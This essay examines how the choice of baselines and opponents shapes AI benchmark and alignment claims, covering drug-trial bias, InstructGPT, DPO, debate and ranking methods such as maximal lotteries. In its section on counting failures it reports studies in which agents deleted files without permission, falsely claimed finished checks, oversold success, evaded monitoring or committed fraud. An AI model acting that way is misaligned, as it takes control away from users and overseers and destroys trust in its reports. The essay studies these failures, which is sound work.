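Drug trials provide a precedent. Heres, Davis and colleagues reviewed trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia with one another (*Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, 2006). They removed the drug names and doses from the abstracts of 30 trials funded by drug companies. Two doctors who didn't know the sponsors then judged which drug each abstract favoured. They picked the sponsor's drug in 27 of the 30 (90%).

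The paper's table of results by sponsor takes pairs of drugs, such as olanzapine and risperidone, and compares the trials that each manufacturer funded. Of the 21 reports, 18 favoured the sponsor's drug, so the winner of the same pair could change with the sponsor. The table has no pair that includes quetiapine, so it does not show the full cycle described in the title.

The researchers found several ways in which a trial's design could have helped the sponsor:

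- **The dose was too high.** Studies from the mid-1990s suggested that risperidone works best at 4 to 8 mg a day, and that more increases side effects without improving results. Some trials allowed up to 12 mg. Competitors consistently used higher doses than the drug's own manufacturer, which used 2 to 6 mg in some of its trials.
- **The dose was too low.** Trials often capped olanzapine at 15 mg a day, although 20 mg was the most effective dose. Some gave clozapine at less than 400 mg a day on average, although patients who had not responded to other drugs did well on 600 or even 900 mg.
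- **One drug started late.** Doctors have to increase risperidone step by step but can start olanzapine at a full dose. In a short trial, olanzapine therefore has more time to work.
- **The patients had already tried the older drug.** Risperidone had been on sale for over five years when some newer drugs arrived. Few trial reports said whether they had excluded people for whom it had already failed.

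Heres and colleagues stress that most of these problems were subtle and that they can't prove any changed a result. They saw no deliberate attempt to mislead. Company trials were often better run than independent ones, some of which had as few as nine patients in a group.

If trials like these do produce a cycle, the cause may be differences in dose rather than intransitive responses in patients. Olanzapine at a good dose and olanzapine at a poor dose are effectively two different opponents. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* later pooled 78 studies with 13,558 participants and found a consistent order, in which olanzapine beat risperidone and quetiapine, and risperidone beat quetiapine. Dose still mattered, since clozapine beat risperidone only when given at more than 400 mg a day.

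An AI model's configuration, meaning its prompt, tools and allowed amount of reasoning, is the closest equivalent to a drug's dose. Patwardhan and colleagues raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points by prompting it to check its work and formatting carefully. Without that prompt, more than half of the PDFs it produced contained stray black squares.

Suppose companies A, B and C have equally good models, and each tunes its own while running the others on default settings. If tuning adds five points to a model's win rate, each company can report a 55% win rate over either of the others. Readers could then find reports that A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, or that A and B each beat the other, even though every judge was consistent and every company reported its results honestly. Heres and colleagues suggested that drug companies ask a competitor to recommend the dose for the competitor's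 drug. AI companies could likewise ask one another how to configure their models.

### How common are weak baselines?

*Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviews research that uses machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow. Of the 76 articles it found that claimed to beat a standard numerical method, 60 (79%) had compared their system with a weak baseline. It also found evidence that researchers tend not to publish negative results, which skews the published results towards wins.

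These articles measure performance rather than preference, but their comparisons can mislead in the same way. A numerical method can usually give a rough answer quickly or an accurate one slowly. If a researcher runs it at very high accuracy and compares its running time with that of a much less accurate neural network, the network will look far faster. The comparison is fair only if both reach about the same accuracy or have the same amount of time.

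The 79% covers only articles in one field that claimed a win, so it can't be used as an estimate for machine learning in general. Weak baselines may well be more common among articles that claim a win than among all comparisons, since a weak baseline makes winning easier.

The 2025 audit *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* examined seven papers claiming that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, had improved language models' reasoning. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), the audit did not find the claimed improvements, because the papers had reported much lower scores for the original models than other researchers had already obtained.

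In this kind of research the baseline is the model before training, so any error in its score changes the claimed improvement by the same amount. Suppose a model scores 50% before training and 65% afterwards. If it would have scored 62% before training with a better prompt, the real gain is 3 points rather than 15. The training may then have mostly taught the model the expected answer format, which a line in the prompt could have done with less effort.

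Seven papers are too few to show how widespread this is, but the audit shows that an evaluator can use a recent, well-known model and still have a weak baseline. It also suggests that readers can easily check a baseline by looking up what others have reported for the same model on the same test.

*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* points out two other choices that can make a system look better. Researchers typically pick which competitors to include, unless the field has an obvious leader, and they can pick which benchmarks to report. A system that beats three opponents on four tests may have lost in comparisons that the researchers didn't report.

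### When an old or ordinary opponent is the right one

Even a weak baseline can be useful if it never changes, because it lets people compare results over time. GPT-4o beat professionals in 12.5% of comparisons and GPT-5 did so in 39.0%, and those figures are comparable because the human work stayed the same. If OpenAI had compared each model only with the one before it, every launch might have shown a win rate of 55% or 60%, and nobody could have told how far the models still were from professional work. A fixed baseline stops being useful once nearly every system beats it, because of the saturation described earlier. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest replacing the human baseline with increasingly strong models as systems improve.

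The best alternative may be one that the user can't get. For someone deciding whether to switch from a company's old model to its new one, the old model is the right opponent. Similarly, a person who posts a medical question on Reddit may have no doctor to ask. Howcroft and colleagues note that these forums often attract people who struggle to get timely care. For them, a volunteer's short reply is a realistic alternative to ChatGPT, so the Reddit study is more relevant than one that compares ChatGPT with the best specialists in the country.

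A claim becomes misleading when it leaves out the description of the baseline. Ayers and colleagues found that people preferred ChatGPT's answers to short replies from volunteer doctors on Reddit. Summarizing this as "ChatGPT is better than doctors" turns those volunteers into a strawman, because it presents them as typical of doctors at work.

A strong baseline can be misleading too. Smaller hospitals often can't afford a drug information centre like Hannover's. Their doctors don't have the centre's experts available, so they wouldn't learn much from knowing that those experts beat ChatGPT almost every time. A more useful test would compare the doctors' decisions with and without the chatbot.

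## Do the same problems affect claims that a model is better aligned?

The same problems affect any claim of better alignment that rests on a win rate, as many do. A model is aligned if it does what its users and developers intend and avoids harm. The standard way to train for this, reinforcement learning from human feedback, starts with people choosing the better of two answers. The developer fits a reward model to their choices and uses it to train the language model. To test the result, the developer usually asks judges to compare the new model's answers with a baseline's. If the judges prefer the new model, the developer calls it better aligned.

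The baseline affects how much a claim of better alignment covers. Beating a model that ignores instructions shows that the new model follows them better, but not that it is honest or safe.

### What did InstructGPT beat?

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and rank the models' answers. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time.

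GPT-3 was trained only to continue text, so when asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might respond with a list of similar requests. The researchers therefore also compared InstructGPT with GPT-3 given a prompt containing examples of instructions and good responses, and InstructGPT's win rate fell to 71%. Without further training of GPT-3, the prompt reduced InstructGPT's lead from about 300 Elo points to about 155.

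The study used other opponents too, and each tested something different:

| InstructGPT's opponent | What a win shows |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | The whole training process makes a text-continuing model more useful |
| GPT-3 with examples in its prompt | Training achieves more than that prompt does |
| GPT-3 after training on human-written answers | Learning from rankings adds something to learning from examples |
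| GPT-3 after training on public collections of language tasks | OpenAI's training data suit customers' requests better than those collections do |

None of these opponents had received a competing form of safety training. The researchers tested for harm separately, with mixed results. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on one test, but showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but much more toxic text when the prompt asked for toxic text, because it also follows harmful instructions better.

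Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their method aligned the model with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than with human values in general.

### More harmless than what?

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic replaced human judgments about harm with a language model's. In the first stage, a model criticised and rewrote its own answers according to a short list of written principles. In the second, a model used such principles to pick the better of two answers, and Anthropic used its choices for reinforcement learning. People still supplied the comparisons about helpfulness.

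Crowdworkers compared the new models with older ones, and the researchers calculated separate Elo scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. One of the older models had been trained only on comparisons about helpfulness. That training rewards a model for complying with any request, so a model with almost any safety training should beat it on harmlessness. A program that refused every request would probably beat it on harmlessness too.

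Another baseline was trained on human comparisons about both helpfulness and harm. Beating it is much more informative because it was trained towards the same two goals. This comparison tests whether AI feedback can replace human feedback about harm. The paper's main claim, that the constitutional models were less harmful at a given level of helpfulness, depends on it. A third possible baseline, the helpful-only model with the principles pasted into its prompt, would test whether the training does more than stating the principles.

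The judges' instructions also affected the harmlessness scores. Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to prefer thoughtful answers to evasive ones when both were harmless. The two older kinds of model, one trained only to be helpful and the other to be both helpful and harmless, then scored closer together on harmlessness than in Anthropic's previous work. The researchers suspected that the new instruction had raised the helpful-only model's score and lowered that of the model trained on both goals, which tended to be evasive. A model's harmlessness lead over a helpful-only model can therefore be large or small depending on how judges treat refusals.

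### Direct Preference Optimization

By 2023 researchers were looking for simpler ways to train on the same preference data. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly, without a separate reward model, to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. Rafailov, Sharma, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) compared DPO with PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning method, in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

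For each Reddit post, the baseline was the summary written by the post's author. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summary to the baseline about 61% of the time and PPO's about 57%. If the Bradley–Terry formula holds, DPO should beat PPO directly about 54% of the time. In a separate direct comparison with slightly different settings, people preferred DPO 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred it 47% or 54% of the time, depending on whether its prompt asked it to consider conciseness.

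The researchers also tested both models on news articles, using human summaries from CNN and the Daily Mail. DPO's win rate fell to 36% and PPO's to 26%. Part of the drop must come from the task, because the models had trained on Reddit posts. But journalists probably also write better summaries than people who add a quick line to a Reddit post. A reader could conclude that DPO summarises better than people do from the Reddit result alone, or worse from the news result alone. The experiment was designed to compare DPO with PPO, and DPO came out ahead both times.

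For dialogue, the baseline was the answer annotators had preferred from each pair in an existing dataset, where an older language model had written both answers. A win against this baseline shows that DPO improves on the better of two samples from that model, but not how it compares with a good assistant of the time.

### When two training methods are nearly equal

DPO soon had dozens of variants, and their developers mostly relied on automated benchmarks to show an improvement. According to *The Progress Illusion*, more than 90% of recent work on preference optimisation reported results only on AlpacaEval. Xu, Gaur and colleagues don't list the papers behind that figure, so it is best treated as a rough estimate. At least one well-known variant, *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024), was tested on three benchmarks. Still, AlpacaEval was clearly the field's usual benchmark, and researchers usually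 defended its validity by citing its close agreement with Chatbot Arena's human ranking.

That agreement covers models of very different quality. A paper on a new training method typically compares two models that are nearly the same, often with the same starting model and slightly different training. Xu, Gaur and colleagues therefore measured agreement again on close pairs only, using a method that Deutsch, Dror and Roth had developed for automatic scores of summaries:

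1. Take the models that appear on both the benchmark and Arena, and treat Arena's order as correct.
2. Keep only the pairs whose benchmark scores differ by less than some margin, such as two points.
3. Calculate Kendall's tau on those pairs alone.

These are the results for the length-corrected version of AlpacaEval. The last column converts tau into a share of pairs, ignoring ties:

| Pairs included | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order as Arena's |
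|---|---|---|
| All | .869 | 93% |
| Less than 10 points apart | .730 | 87% |
| Less than 5 points apart | .517 | 76% |
| Less than 2 points apart | .196 | 60% |
| Less than 1 point apart | .280 | 64% |

The researchers estimate that the typical improvement in recent papers is about two points. When two models' AlpacaEval scores differ by less than that, their order matches human voters' ranking only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Arena-Hard's tau fell similarly, from .773 over all pairs to .207 for pairs within two points of each other.

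Changing the baseline didn't solve the problem. Xu, Gaur and colleagues tried 20 AlpacaEval baselines, grouped by strength. For pairs within two points of each other, average agreement ranged from −.006 to .136 across the groups, so no group could reliably order these pairs.

The exact figures are less reliable than the pattern. Close pairs are scarce, and the results table doesn't give their number. If there were 50 within two points, the .196 would have a standard error of about .14, even treating the pairs as independent. MixEval-Hard, another benchmark in the table, has a tau of exactly −1 for pairs less than 0.3 points apart. This means every such pair was in the wrong order, which is hard to believe unless there were only a handful. The table has no figure for WildBench at the typical improvement, because fewer than 15 pairs were that close.

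Even a very good benchmark would agree with Arena less often on close pairs. Models that score nearly the same on AlpacaEval are often close on Arena too, so Arena must rank some of them in the wrong order. Chance alone can also move an AlpacaEval score by more than a point. So the low agreement doesn't prove that AlpacaEval measures the wrong thing, but it does undermine a paper whose only evidence is a two-point gain.

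The tested pairs also don't closely resemble the ones in those papers. They are public models that happen to have similar scores, often from different developers, whereas a paper's two models usually share a starting model. Sharing a starting model could make a comparison more reliable, because fewer irrelevant differences influence the judge, or less reliable, because the answers are so alike. Some papers also claim larger gains. *SimPO* reported beating DPO by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval, and the benchmark is much more dependable at that margin.

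Comparing the two models directly, rather than comparing each with GPT-4 Turbo as these papers do, would reduce some of the uncertainty. Suppose one model wins 20% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo and the other wins 22%. With 805 prompts and independent errors, that gap is about one standard error. Under Bradley–Terry, the second model should win about 53% of direct comparisons with the first on the same prompts, which is 1.7 standard errors from an even split. The direct test would give stronger evidence with half as many comparisons.

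### Does debate help a judge find the truth?

More careful comparisons don't help if the judge can't tell which answer is right. A model trained on such a judge's preferences may learn to be convincing instead of correct. One proposed solution is debate, in which two strong models argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge, human or machine, decides between them. Researchers usually test debate on questions with known answers, so they can count how often the judge is right. To show that debate helps, they also need a baseline to compare that accuracy with.

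Many studies use consultancy, in which the judge hears from a single adviser who argues for one answer. The experimenters usually assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people played all the roles. The debaters could read a long story, and the judges had to answer questions about it using the debaters' arguments and quotations. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter.

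Khan, Hughes, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran similar tests with language models as debaters. Human judges answered 88% of questions correctly after a debate and 60% without help. Weaker language models acting as judges answered 76% and 48% correctly. Both gains are 28 points, far more than the 10 points in the earlier study, but the gains in the two studies measure different things. Judges working alone hadn't seen the story, so much of the 28-point gain may come from learning what it says, which a single honest adviser could also have told them.

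The adviser's freedom matters as well. If $r$ is the share of questions on which the adviser argues for the right answer, the judge's accuracy in consultancy is

$$\text{accuracy} = r\,h + (1-r)\,w$$

where $h$ is the judge's accuracy when the adviser argues for the right answer and $w$ is its accuracy when the adviser argues for the wrong one. Suppose $h$ is 90% and $w$ is 40%. With sides assigned at random, $r$ is one half and the judge is right 65% of the time. If the adviser can choose a side and is right on 90% of questions, the judge's accuracy rises to 85%. A debate in which the judge is right 80% of the time would beat the first adviser by 15 points and lose to the second by 5.

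This is plausible for the story questions, because people who can read the whole story answer roughly 93% of them correctly. So a judge who simply accepted an honest reader's answer would do better than the judges in either debate study.

Random assignment is still fair to consultancy. Debate's supporters worry about advisers that know more than the judge and may want to mislead it, and an adviser assigned a wrong answer is a reasonable stand-in for one. Consultancy with random assignment is a weak baseline only for the claim that debate is better than asking a good model for its honest opinion.

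*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with several of these baselines. When the models were assigned sides, debate beat consultancy on every type of task. Debate also beat the judge answering alone when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, but the results were mixed on mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge saw the same question as the debaters. When the models could choose which answer to defend, wrong answers convinced the judge less often in debate than in consultancy. That last result is better evidence for debate than another win over a consultant with a randomly assigned side.

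| Baseline | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Judge alone, without the text | Does debate give the judge useful information? |
| Judge alone, with the same information | Do the arguments improve the judge's reasoning? |
| One adviser with a randomly assigned side | Does an opposing voice protect the judge from a misleading adviser? |
| One adviser who chooses a side | Is debate better than ordinary advice from a strong model? |

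More recent work has tested debate on questions about which judges already hold strong views. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people to judge claims about COVID-19 and found that debate improved their accuracy by about 10% compared with a single adviser. This comparison again mainly measures the benefit of hearing a second side.

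### Counting what models do

An evaluator can count how often a model does something it shouldn't, instead of asking which answer people prefer. On October 8, 2026, Arena introduced its Alignment Index, which it describes as a measure of how well models act in line with human intent. The index compares 27 models across 90,000 sessions in which people used AI agents for their own tasks. According to IT之家, it focuses on three failures: taking actions the user didn't ask for, attributing statements or facts to the wrong source, and falsely claiming to have finished a task.

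GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest-scoring models. Arena found that alignment had improved across generations, but that even the best models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they hadn't.

A failure count avoids the problems that come from choosing an opponent. If a model deletes files without permission in 2% of sessions, that figure doesn't change when a 28th model joins, and three models' failure rates can't form a cycle. (This holds for the raw rates. An index that rescales them against the average model would depend on the pool again.)

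Replacing human voters with language models doesn't solve the problem by itself. *EigenBench*, by Chang, Piff and colleagues, has language models judge one another on a value such as kindness, then averages their verdicts, giving more weight to judges that themselves score well. In a simplified version, suppose models A and B each give 60% of their trust to themselves and 40% to the other, so they tie. Now add a copy of A, and let each judge keep the same 3-to-2 preference for any model of its own kind over any other. A and its copy now score 35% each, and B scores 30%. The copy is both a new competitor and a new judge, and as a judge it favours A and itself over B. Such favouritism is common. Arena found that model judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do.

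Failure rates still depend on the tasks tested. *FraudBench* (Kolt, 2026) tested 20 models on 159 business scenarios based on real US court cases, each of which gave the model an opportunity to deceive someone. Without added pressure, the overall fraud rate was 3.0% when models advised a user, 14.7% when they drafted a message and 21.4% when they acted on the user's behalf. The average is 13% if the three tasks are weighted equally. A test made up only of advice would have made the same models look more honest, with a fraud rate about a quarter of that average.

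Real sessions make this particularly difficult, because different models may get different work. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce. In the public part of the data, agents severely oversold their success in 1.8% of sessions and severely evaded monitoring in 1.9%. But each model had handled a different, non-random set of sessions, so Zhang warns that comparisons between models aren't reliable. If people save their hardest work for the best model, that model has more chances to fail.

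Arena's index has the same weakness unless similar requests reach all 27 models. The software around a model matters too, since Arena describes an agent as a model plus a "harness" of tools and other components. Sampling error is a smaller problem. If the 90,000 sessions were spread evenly, each model would have about 3,300, enough to measure a 2% failure rate to within about half a percentage point. A model with a 2.0% failure rate could therefore easily rank below one with a 2.3% failure rate.

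Scripted tests give up some realism to put every model in the same situation. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, wrote 904 scenarios with conflicting instructions, simulated tools and escalating conversations, and had human raters check that they were realistic. On December 3, Arena published a safety ranking of 15 open-weight models, all tested on the same 735 harmful requests taken from real conversations. Each model tried each request five times in a sandbox without internet access, according to 凤凰网's *Arena首份智能体安全榜* (2026). On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs, which is the relevant rate for a user who asks once. They complied at least once in five tries with 28.8% of requests, which is more relevant to an attacker who keeps trying.

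A more capable model can also look more honest because it has fewer failures to hide. Suppose model A fails at 20% of its tasks and hides half of those failures, while model B fails at 4% and hides all of them. A makes false claims on 10% of tasks and B on only 4%, so B looks more honest even though it never admits a failure. Counting false claims per failed task would reverse the order. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that scores on many safety benchmarks closely track general capability, so some of the improvement across generations in Arena's results may reflect more competent models.

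A ranking based only on how rarely models comply with harmful requests has the same flaw as comparing a harmless model with a helpful-only one, because a model that refuses everything would come first. The Safety Index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) therefore also measures whether models still answer harmless requests. Any single score that combines these measures depends on how the two are weighted. Suppose model X refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones, while model Y refuses 90% and answers 95%. With equal weights, Y leads by 92.5 to 89.5. If refusing harmful requests counts three times as much, X leads by about 94 to 91.

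## Which evaluation designs resist the choice of opponent?

Any ranking built from comparisons depends to some extent on the choice of opponents. Evaluators can reduce this dependence by running more comparisons, choosing the baseline more carefully, or changing how they turn the results into a ranking.

### Letting every system meet every other

A round robin needs no fixed baseline. Xu, Ruis and colleagues held one among 20 models on AlpacaEval's prompts, fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the results, and checked the ranking against Arena's. They did this with and without AlpacaEval's statistical correction for answer length. The last two columns convert Kendall's tau into the number of pairs, out of 190, that disagree with Arena's order:

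| | Tau, fixed baseline | Tau, round robin | Wrong pairs, fixed baseline | Wrong pairs, round robin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without length correction | .632 | .684 | 35 | 30 |
| With length correction | .821 | .863 | 17 | 13 |

With the correction, the round robin fixed four pairs and took ten times as many comparisons. The correction alone fixed 18 pairs and needed no new judgments, so a developer on a tight budget should start with the correction.

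Four pairs could be luck. The round robin also did better on average across thousands of random subsets of the models, but those subsets all came from the same 20. Part of the gain may also be due to AlpacaEval's baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, which is one of the strongest of the 20 models. A mid-ranked baseline might have closed some of the gap with a tenth of the round robin's comparisons.

A round robin replaces dependence on one opponent with dependence on the pool, so clones and weak systems can still change the order.

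### Swiss-style matching

Chess tournaments with too many players for a round robin often use the Swiss system, which pairs players with similar records. Xu, Ruis and colleagues adapted it for language models as Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking (SWIM):

1. Start the ranking with one randomly chosen model.
2. Pick a new model and compare it, on every prompt, with a random model from the ranking.
3. Fit Bradley–Terry scores to all the results so far.
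4. Compare the new model with the one whose score is now closest to its own, skipping any it has already met, and refit the scores.
5. Repeat step 4 until the new model has met $\log_2 s$ opponents, rounded up, where $s$ is the number of models already ranked. Then add it to the ranking and go back to step 2.

By this rule, ranking 20 models takes 65 pairings, compared with 190 for a round robin and 19 for a fixed baseline. The saving over a round robin grows with the number of models. Adding a hundredth model takes 7 pairings instead of 99, or about $140 instead of $2,000 at Arena-Hard's price.

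SWIM agreed with Arena almost exactly as well as the round robin did. But the researchers tested it only without the length correction, and both methods still put about 30 pairs in the wrong order. SWIM mostly compares close neighbours, so those pairs influence the scores most if the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't describe the judge well. That may suit readers who care about neighbours. The schedule also depends on the random order in which models enter, so a second run could produce a different ranking.

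### Choosing a better baseline

Many evaluators will keep using a baseline because it is cheap. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend using one only when the question requires it:

| What the evaluator wants to know | What to compare |
|---|---|
| How one new method does against its rivals | The new method with each rival |
| How two or three systems rank | Every pair |
| The answer to a few specific questions | Only the pairs those questions concern |
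| How four or more systems rank | Each system with a mid-ranked baseline |

Comparing each of three systems with an outside baseline takes three pairings, the same number as comparing them with one another. Four systems require four pairings with the baseline but six with one another, and the difference grows as more systems are added.

In the first row, the new method is the baseline, so every result compares it directly with a rival. But the evaluator shouldn't use those results to rank the rivals against each other.

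The recommended way to choose a baseline for a full ranking is to use an existing leaderboard to rule out the strongest and weakest candidates, then run a small pilot. The pilot measures how often a candidate gives informative comparisons, in which two systems get different verdicts against it. With ten prompts and at least eight systems, the pilot's figures correlated above .91 with those from all 750 prompts. Testing one candidate against eight systems on ten prompts takes only 80 judgments.

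The pilot is more useful for ruling out bad baselines than for finding the best one. The share of informative comparisons explained about 59% of the variation in how well the baselines reproduced the round robin. Gemma 3 27B reproduced it best, although 12 of the other 21 baselines had a larger share of informative comparisons. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also recommend publishing this share with the results, which would let readers see how much of the benchmark separated the systems.

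A mid-ranked baseline falls in the rankings as models improve, so the evaluator has to replace it, and the new scores aren't comparable with the old ones. Running both baselines for a while would at least show how the scores changed, but it would require twice as many comparisons.

### Using several baselines

WildBench averages each system's scores against three baselines. Xu, Gaur and colleagues found that the average agreed with Arena better than any one baseline did, with a tau of .900 versus .852 to .890. That means the average ordered about 10 of the 210 model pairs differently from Arena, compared with 11 to 15 for a single baseline.

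The improvement looked much larger for pairs within two points of each other, but this isn't good evidence because there are few such pairs and the set changes with the baseline. The average had a tau of .455 on these close pairs, while the single baselines ranged from −.429 to 0. In the published scores, only 11 pairs are that close on the average, and 8 of them are in Arena's order. With Llama 2 70B as the only baseline, 7 pairs are that close, and 2 of them are in Arena's order.

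Using three baselines requires three times as many judgments as using one. To separate the benefit of variety from that of extra judgments, the researchers ran AlpacaEval with opponents drawn at random from several groups of baselines, keeping the total number of comparisons the same. Six mixtures had an overall tau of .672 to .717, while single baselines averaged .705 to .752, depending on their strength, so variety alone didn't help. WildBench's small gain may come from having more judgments.

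Adding baselines on Arena-Hard brought the ranking closer to the round robin, as it must, since using all 22 gives the round robin itself. But avoiding a bad first choice mattered more. The ranking from a single baseline picked at random had an average tau of about .9 with the round robin, compared with .82 when the baseline was o3, the strongest model.

### Returning a lottery instead of a ranking

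When A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, better sampling can't settle which system should win. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds on a voting rule that allows for such cycles. A maximal lottery gives each system a probability, chosen so that a system drawn at random with those probabilities wins at least half of its comparisons against any opponent. Every set of results has at least one such lottery, and a computer can find one quickly.

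The earlier cycle, in which each system beats the next 67% of the time, is easy to solve by hand. Call the probabilities $a$, $b$ and $c$. Against opponent A, the lottery tends to win when it draws C and lose when it draws B. Both margins are the same size, so it breaks even or better only if $c \ge b$. Against B it needs $a \ge c$, and against C it needs $b \ge a$. Together,

$$a \ge c \ge b \ge a$$

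so all three must be equal, and each system gets one third.

A round robin also returns a tie here, but adding a copy of A puts C first, with an average of 56%. In the lottery, the two versions of A share A's third, and B and C keep theirs. The lottery is clone-proof, or clone-invariant, which means that adding an exact copy of one system doesn't change the result for any of the others. A developer therefore can't lower one rival's result or raise another's just by entering 27 near-identical variants.

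If one system beats every other, the lottery gives that system 100% of the probability. For example, if A beats B 55% of the time and C 60% of the time, and B beats C 80% of the time, the lottery picks A, but a round robin ranks B first. Liu and colleagues prove that, without exact ties, the lottery splits the probability only when no system beats all the others, and then it splits it among at least three systems.

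However, the probabilities aren't quality scores, because a system's probability can fall when the system improves. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 70%, and C beats A 80%. In a three-system cycle, each system's probability is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. Those margins are 40 points for A, 60 for B and 20 for C, so A gets 33%, B 50% and C 17%. If C improves and beats A 90% of the time, C's probability falls to 14%, because the lottery draws B more often to offset C's larger margin over A.

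Readers can treat the systems with a positive probability as a top group. Many will find this less satisfying than a ranking, and it doesn't order the remaining systems.

### How a small change in users changes the lottery

Khalaf and colleagues show that maximal lotteries can be very sensitive to who votes. In their example, English-speaking users prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and X to Z, each 80% of the time. Spanish-speaking users agree about the first two pairs but prefer Z to X 80% of the time.

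If 51% of votes come from English speakers, X beats both others and the lottery gives it 100%. At 49%, Z narrowly beats X, which creates a cycle, and the lottery gives X and Z 49.5% each and Y 1%, even though Y still beats Z 80% of the time. The round-robin averages barely change, and at 49% they are about 65% for X, 50% for Y and 35% for Z. So under the method that best resists clones, a two-point change in the mix of users can make Z a co-winner despite having the lowest average of the three.

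The robust lottery maximises the worst result over a range of possible user mixes. The evaluator calculates separate win rates for each group of users, decides how much of the mix could plausibly shift from one group to another, and solves for the probability of picking each model. On Arena votes grouped by the language of the prompt, the ordinary lottery picked only Gemini 2.5 Pro. When any mix of languages was allowed, the robust lottery spread its probability over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4.

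On votes held back for testing, the robust lottery improved the win rate in the worst-served group and slightly lowered it in the best-served one. It also generalised better, with a gap of about 2% between its win rates on the original and held-back votes, compared with 6% for the ordinary lottery. The robust lottery resists both exact copies and slightly worse ones, which matters because a developer's variants are rarely identical.

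The evaluator still has to choose the groups. Arena's public data identify only the language, so a lottery that is safe across languages may serve programmers or poets badly.

Missing comparisons are another problem, because the definition treats two systems that were never compared as tied. This can put an old, weak model in the top group if it was never compared with the current champion. A lottery that draws the champion almost every time and the old model very occasionally can still at least tie with every system. Arena has hundreds of retired systems, so an evaluator would need to restrict the pool or estimate the missing results before applying the definition.

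### Nash averaging and deviation ratings

Nash averaging uses the same idea to score every system. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) describes a game in which two players each pick a system and the player with the better system wins. A Nash equilibrium of this game, a way of picking that neither player can improve on, is a maximal lottery. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads probability most evenly across the systems. Each system's score is its expected result against a system drawn from that lottery.

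Nash averaging is clone-proof, so an evaluator can include every available system without easy opponents distorting the scores. But in the 55/60/80 example, the equilibrium puts all its weight on A, so every system's score is its result against A. Whenever one system beats all the others, Nash averaging is a fixed-baseline benchmark with the strongest system as its baseline. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that the strongest system was the worst of 22 baselines for ranking the others. Nash averaging therefore identifies the winner reliably but may rank the other systems poorly.

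Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the method takes control away from users, who may have good reasons to disagree with its weights. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that when the game also includes a choice of task, the equilibrium may assess systems on only a few tasks and ignore most of the data. Clone-proofness for tasks also prevents evaluators from making a task count for more by repeating it. If half of a benchmark's prompts concern coding because half of its users write code, an evaluator may want those prompts to count for half.

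*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends clone-proof scoring to games with more than two players. In its language-model game, two players each choose a model, and a third chooses a task and earns more when it separates the two models. The method finds a joint plan for the three players that makes switching away from it as unprofitable as possible. A model's rating is what a player would gain by always choosing that model instead of following the plan, so it is never above zero.

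They tested this on LiveBench, a set of 18 tasks, using scores from August 2024. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro tied for first because each was particularly good at a different task. A simple average and Elo both gave the four different ranks. The tie is arguably the better answer for someone who doesn't know which task they will need, but someone who does know would learn more from the score on that task.

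LiveBench scores every model on every task, whereas each Arena prompt has answers from only two models. Marris and colleagues chose LiveBench for this reason, so their result doesn't show how well the method would work on sparse human votes.

### Finding the order with the fewest contradictions

The Kemeny–Young method produces a full ranking by choosing the order that contradicts the fewest comparisons. In the 55/60/80 example, with 100 comparisons per pair, the order A, B, C contradicts 45 + 40 + 20 = 105 comparisons. Swapping A and B raises that to 115, so A ranks first, as it should if the head-to-head result matters most.

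Checking every possible order quickly becomes impossible, because 20 systems can be ordered in more than two quintillion ways. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, give each system a score and replace the count of contradictions with a smooth penalty. The penalty for a comparison is close to zero if the winner's score is much higher than the loser's and close to one if it is much lower, so a computer can improve the scores step by step. *Approximating Condorcet Ordering for Vector-valued Mathematical Morphology* (2025), which reviews the method, notes that changing the set of options means solving the problem again.

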